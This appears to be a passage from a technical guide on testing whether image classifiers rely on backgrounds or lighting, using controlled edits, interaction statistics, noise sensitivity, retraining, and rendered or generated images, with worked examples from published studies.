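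6. Repeat the test on fresh images and retrained networks. The images that suggested the hypothesis will tend to fit it, and one network may have a quirk that others with the same training lack.

*Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (Mital, Malzard and colleagues, 2024) describes a systematic way to compare saliency maps from a detector that finds and classifies vehicles in infrared images. When the detector mistook class A for class B, the researchers averaged Kernel SHAP maps over many images to get three maps: A recognised correctly, B recognised correctly, and A mistaken for B. They did this separately for each 5° of viewing angle, because a vehicle looks different from different sides. If the maps for B and for the mistake highlight the same place, and the images look alike there, the two classes share a feature that may cause the confusion. The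 researchers noticed, for example, that the hot bonnet of an SUV resembled the hot exhaust of a BTR70, an armoured personnel carrier, when the two vehicles were facing in nearly opposite directions.

The fourth step needs a control edit, because many misread signs are borderline cases and almost any change to the picture will correct some of them. Suppose replacing the trees with houses corrects 30 of 100 misread signs, but swapping in different trees corrects 18. Only the 12 extra corrections are evidence that the type of background mattered.

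### Testing lighting and background together

If the hypothesis involves two factors, the engineer has to vary both. Suppose she has four pictures of each of 500 signs, by day and by night, with the usual background and with a swapped one. These figures for the classifier's accuracy are invented:

| | Usual background | Swapped background | Cost of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
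| Night | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Cost of darkness | 10 points | 30 points | |

If the two costs simply added up, accuracy at night on swapped backgrounds would be 95 − 5 − 10 = 80%. It is 20 points lower. This difference is the interaction:

interaction = (85 − 60) − (95 − 90) = 20 points

The classifier apparently doesn't need the usual background by day but often does at night. The either-cue model behaves the same way, since the trees don't affect its score until a shadow falls on the sign.

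No single saliency map could show this, because each map describes one photograph from one of the four cells. A map of a night photograph might highlight the trees, but it wouldn't show what the same trees would contribute by day. Comparing a day map with a night map wouldn't be enough either. In the additive toy model, a shadow moved most of the attribution to the trees, even though removing them had the same effect with or without the shadow.

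The figures also show why dividing errors among causes can be a mistake. The classifier misreads 40 of every 100 signs at night on swapped backgrounds. Restoring the usual background would correct 25 of these errors, daylight would correct 30, and both changes together would correct 35. If better conditions never spoil a correct answer, at least 25 + 30 − 35 = 20 of the errors could be corrected by either change alone.

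The interaction needs an error margin. If the four cells contained different signs, 500 in each, its standard error would be

√[Σ p(1 − p)/n] = √[(0.0475 + 0.09 + 0.1275 + 0.24)/500] = 0.032

where p is the accuracy in a cell and n the number of signs. The 95% interval would run from about 14 to 26 points. With only 50 signs per cell it would be 20 ± 20, and she could hardly rule out that there was no interaction at all.

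As she has the same signs in all four cells, she can do better by computing the interaction for each sign:

dᵢ = (night, usual − night, swapped) − (day, usual − day, swapped)

Each term is 1 if the classifier read sign i correctly and 0 if it didn't. The average of dᵢ is again the interaction, and its standard error is the standard deviation of dᵢ divided by √n. This usually gives a narrower interval. If she has several video frames of one sign, she should average them first, because nearly identical frames add little information.

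These intervals reflect only the choice of signs. To find out whether the result holds for other networks trained the same way, she has to train some. If five networks had interactions of 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26 points, the average would be 20 ± 6, which is an estimate for the training method rather than for one network.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. By day, swapping the background reduces the odds of a correct answer from 19 to 1 to 9 to 1, a factor of 2.1. At night, it reduces them from 5.7 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, a factor of 3.8. The interaction is still present, but it looks smaller than it does in percentage points. If accuracy at night with the swapped background had been 73%, the factor would have been 2.1 both by day and at night, even though the swap would have lowered accuracy by 12 points at night and only 5 by day.

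### What swapping a background costs by itself

Results from Xiao and colleagues show how much a control edit can change the estimated effect of a background. Their ResNet-50, trained on all of ImageNet, classified 96.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 82.3% when the background came from another image of the same class, and to 76.3% when it came from a random class. Random-class backgrounds therefore lowered accuracy by 19.9 points, but same-class backgrounds lowered it by 13.9, which leaves 6.0 points to attribute to the background's class. This is a cautious estimate of the effect. The nine classes were broad, so a new background from the same class may also have suited the object less well, and some of the 13.9 points may be due to that mismatch.

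Bersch and colleagues found a further way to separate the background's effect from the effects of pasting, which was to vary the mismatch by degrees. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights uᵢ for every class i, and related classes tend to have similar lists. The researchers defined the distance between two classes as

D = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

and averaged it, after putting the values on a common scale, over ten networks. They then pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds at increasing distances. Every composite has a pasted edge, so the edge alone can't explain why accuracy kept falling as the distance grew.

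Accuracy could still have declined because objects stood out more sharply against unrelated backgrounds. The researchers checked this on 30,000 further composites by controlling for the jump in the image at the object's boundary, the object's size and position, and the particular object and background. In all 35 models, accuracy still fell as the distance between object and background grew. The decline depended on how they measured distance, and distances from WordNet, a dictionary of related concepts, gave a different curve. "Unrelated" here means unrelated in the way that image classifiers group things, which isn't always how a person would.

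### Adding noise to the object or the background

An engineer can also leave the scene as it is and disturb one part of it. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, outlined the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs and added random noise either inside or outside the outline. They used seven strengths of noise and ten random draws for each, which comes to about 350,000 trials per model. Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object and a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and let ā be the average of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is then

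RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

RFS is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background, negative if the reverse is true, and always between −1 and 1. Because some networks tolerate noise better than others, RFS divides the gap between the two accuracies by the largest gap possible at their average. Suppose one network scores 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background, while another scores 90% and 96%. The first has the larger gap, but its RFS is 0.20/0.60 = 0.33 and the second's is 0.06/0.14 = 0.43, because the second network's average of 93% allows a gap of at most 14 points.

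Adversarially trained ResNets, which learn from images with small disturbances chosen to cause errors, had the lowest RFS of all the groups. In vision transformers, RFS rose with the strength of the noise, while in ResNets it hardly changed. RFS also varied with the class of object, and several networks were often more sensitive to noise around a ship than to noise on it.

Moayeri and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM maps and measured how well the highlighted area overlapped with the object. The average overlap was similar for all the networks, although their RFS differed widely, so the maps would have given an engineer little help in choosing the network that relied least on the background. The maps were more useful for finding possible causes of failure. When the researchers sorted the photographs by how little of the map's weight fell on the object, they found ships that the networks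 apparently recognised by water and birds that they recognised by twigs.

Adding noise to the background is a narrower test than swapping it. The trees behind a sign remain recognisable under moderate noise, so a classifier that relies on them heavily may lose no accuracy. A high RFS therefore doesn't show that the classifier would stay accurate on a different road.

### Removing one part and retraining

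Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, used interventions to check a dataset. They photographed more than three million small objects, mostly food, as these fell through a sorting machine in front of a blue light. They recorded one class at a time, so a slight change in the lighting between sessions could have given the class away. To find out, they made two further versions of their pictures of seven types of almond, one with plain blue in place of the background and one with plain blue in place of the almond. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version and tested it on all three:

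| Trained on | Original images | Background removed | Almond removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.60% | 91.35% | 13.97% |
| Background removed | 95.79% | 94.97% | 13.97% |
| Almond removed | 18.81% | 18.81% | 18.81% |

Random guessing among seven classes would be right about 14% of the time. The network in the bottom row did slightly better, but a network that always predicted the same common class would also produce three identical figures like these. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that the backgrounds contain no useful clue and that the network doesn't use them.

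The results from the retrained networks support the claim about the clue. The network that had never seen a real background did as well on the original images as the one trained on them. The claim about use is less certain, because removing the background lowered the first network's accuracy by 4.25 percentage points. With about 2,700 test images, that is far more than chance would explain. Either the network relied on the background a little, or the plain blue and the cut edges disrupted its predictions. A network can respond to a background even when it contains no information about the class.

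The check can't reveal a tint in the light that also fell on the objects, and neither can the maps of leaves on a plain background. The researchers tested separately for changes in the lighting by comparing a white reference card with stored values.

### Edited backgrounds beside error maps

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* pairs interventions with maps of the same model. As described earlier, a diffusion classifier picks the class whose description allows the best reconstruction of the picture. The researchers tested one on pictures from 20 classes in which an earlier team had changed only the background, and compared it with OpenCLIP:

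| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.43% | 97.52% |
| Generated from the name of the object's class | 96.95% | 99.62% |
| Generated from a caption of the picture | 84.95% | 94.48% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.76% | 92.00% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.38% | 90.10% |

Conflicting colours lowered accuracy by 14.7 points for the diffusion classifier and 5.5 for OpenCLIP, and conflicting textures lowered it by 19.1 and 7.4. The paper's text gives OpenCLIP's loss as about 2 points, which doesn't match its own table. A background made to suit the class raised the accuracy of both models.

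The researchers also drew heat maps of the reconstruction error. Most of the error lay on the background, even in the unaltered pictures, and more so after the conflicting edits. This fits the accuracies, which show that the background affects the classifier's choice, but the maps would have been weak evidence by themselves. Suppose the description "dog" leaves an error of 10 on the object and 100 on the background, and "cat" leaves 14 and 100. About nine tenths of the error is on the background, yet the classifier chooses "dog" only because its error on the object is smaller. The choice depends on how the error differs between descriptions, so a map of that difference would come closer to explaining it.

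### Rendered scenes

An engineer can use a renderer to produce all four cells of the lighting-by-background test from one 3D model of the sign. The sign stays in exactly the same place and has no cut edge. The same control over the scene allowed Sielemann and colleagues to build six sets of signs that differ only in camera angle and background correlation.

The settings may be less independent than they look. In Synset Signset Germany, the same picture provides both the surroundings and the light. If the engineer swaps a forest for a street, she also changes the light on the sign, and she can't tell which change altered the classifier's answer. She could light the sign with the forest and show the street behind it, but then the light on the sign wouldn't match the scene, which is itself unusual.

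Rendered materials can also look unrealistic. Mital and colleagues rendered their vehicles with Unity, a game engine, and at first the SUV's surface was too smooth and showed gradients from bright to dark that the real infrared images did not have. They also left out daytime images to avoid simulating sunlight, but someone studying lighting can't take that shortcut. Before testing anything else, an engineer should check that her classifier does about as well on rendered signs under ordinary conditions as on real ones. If it doesn't, it may be responding to the rendering.

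### Generated images

If no 3D model exists, an image generator can make the change. Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024), in *DEPICT*, do this with captions:

1. They describe each test image with a caption that lists the concepts in it, such as "2 person, 1 couch".
2. They generate a new image from every caption and measure the classifier's performance a′ on these images.
3. They shuffle one concept j among the captions and leave the others alone. A couch might disappear from one caption and turn up in another.
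4. They generate images from the shuffled captions and measure the performance aⱼ.

The importance of the concept is a′ − aⱼ, the drop in accuracy after the concept is shuffled among the captions. Suppose half the captions mention trees, and a classifier is always correct before shuffling because it answers "wildlife crossing" exactly when there are trees. After shuffling, the trees are unrelated to the sign, and accuracy falls from 100% to about 50%. Both sets of images come from the generator, so the generator's general style can't explain the drop. Same-class backgrounds control for the effects of pasting in the same way.

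To test the method, Jabbour and colleagues built classifiers that detect a list of concepts and add them up with known weights. These weights state how much each classifier relies on each concept. The table shows how closely three methods agreed with them, where 1 is perfect correlation:

| Classifiers | DEPICT | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for coloured shapes | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
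| 15 for scenes, each with one dominant concept | 0.73 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| 6 for scenes, with several concepts | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

For the shapes and the dominant concepts, DEPICT was clearly better. In the last row, DEPICT's 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.66 and largely overlaps with LIME's, so their ranking could be due to chance. The six classifiers in that row are also the most realistic, because the researchers hadn't forced them to rely on anything in particular.

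The comparison is somewhat unfair to the saliency maps. The researchers ranked concepts from the maps by measuring how well each highlighted area matched an object's outline. A small object can determine the classifier's prediction and still score badly, because the highlight on a coarse map is much larger than the object.

The researchers give three conditions for trusting DEPICT. The captions must contain the relevant concepts in a form that can be shuffled. The classifier must perform about as well on generated images as on real ones, which was true of only three of the six realistic scene classifiers. And shuffling one concept must not change the others. With chest X-rays, they shuffled the patient's age, sex or high body mass index in the text that guided the generator. The AUC of a pneumonia classifier they had trained to rely on body mass index fell from 0.97 to 0.70, but a second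 network used to check the images detected changes in signs such as lung opacity too. The researchers therefore advise caution about how much of the drop to attribute to body mass index. Similarly, an engineer who asks a generator for the same road at night may also get headlights and wet asphalt.

DEPICT also generates each picture from scratch, so it measures how much a classifier relies on a concept across a whole dataset and can't show why the classifier misread one particular sign. To find that out, she would have to repaint part of the original photograph, which would introduce the artefacts already described for covered and inpainted objects.

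### Does a successful repair confirm the diagnosis?

Engineers often treat a successful repair as proof that they had found the fault. Mital and colleagues did not stop at comparing maps. They changed the rendered training images to remove the confusions they had found, and retrained the detector. Their measure, mAP50, is the average precision over the classes when a detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps sufficiently with the true one. Each figure is an average over four random starts:

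| Training images | mAP50 |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 90.0% |
| Real and rendered images | 94.6% |
| With a more realistic SUV | 95.7% |
| With a darkened engine on the ZSU23 | 95.7% |
| With both changes | 96.1% |

The researchers made the SUV's surface less smooth, so that its body and rear looked more like those in real images. The number of SUVs that the detector misclassified as the BTR70 fell from 57 to 24. The researchers also made the hot engine panel of the ZSU23, an anti-aircraft vehicle, much darker than it really is, so that the detector would stop associating a bright spot with both vehicles.

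Retraining alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because two standard methods that emphasise difficult examples left mAP50 at 94.4% and 94.5%. But the gain doesn't show that the maps had identified the cause, because more realistic training images might help whichever part of the SUV the detector had been using. The darkened engine is a better test, since it made the images less realistic. However, mistakes involving the ZSU23 also became much rarer on the side of the vehicle that the researchers had not modified. They suggest that the change affected features the detector recognises over the whole vehicle. If so, the repair was less specific than the diagnosis implied.

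The darkened engine also improved two larger versions of the detector by only 0.2 and 0.3 points. Mital and colleagues expected some variation because they had based the changes on maps of the smallest version. They also used test images both to compute SHAP maps and to measure the gain. If these were the same images, the gain may be smaller on new ones.

Retraining on swapped backgrounds has a similar ambiguity. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such images was 17.3 points higher than that of a network with ordinary training. In the two examples they show, its saliency maps also put more weight on the object. The network had learned not to depend on the background, but it had also trained on thousands of images with pasted edges, and getting used to those edges may explain some of the gain. Its lower accuracy on ordinary photographs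 supports the diagnosis, since we would expect that result if it had given up a clue that was useful there.

A comparison repair would help to settle such cases. For the SUV, this would mean retouching an equally large part of the vehicle that the maps had not marked, then retraining the detector in the same way. If that also raised mAP50 by about a point, there would be no reason to credit the maps with the gain. Retraining can't reveal what the original detector relied on, however. Testing that would still require darkening the bonnet in the real images that the original detector misread and checking whether it then recognised the SUV.
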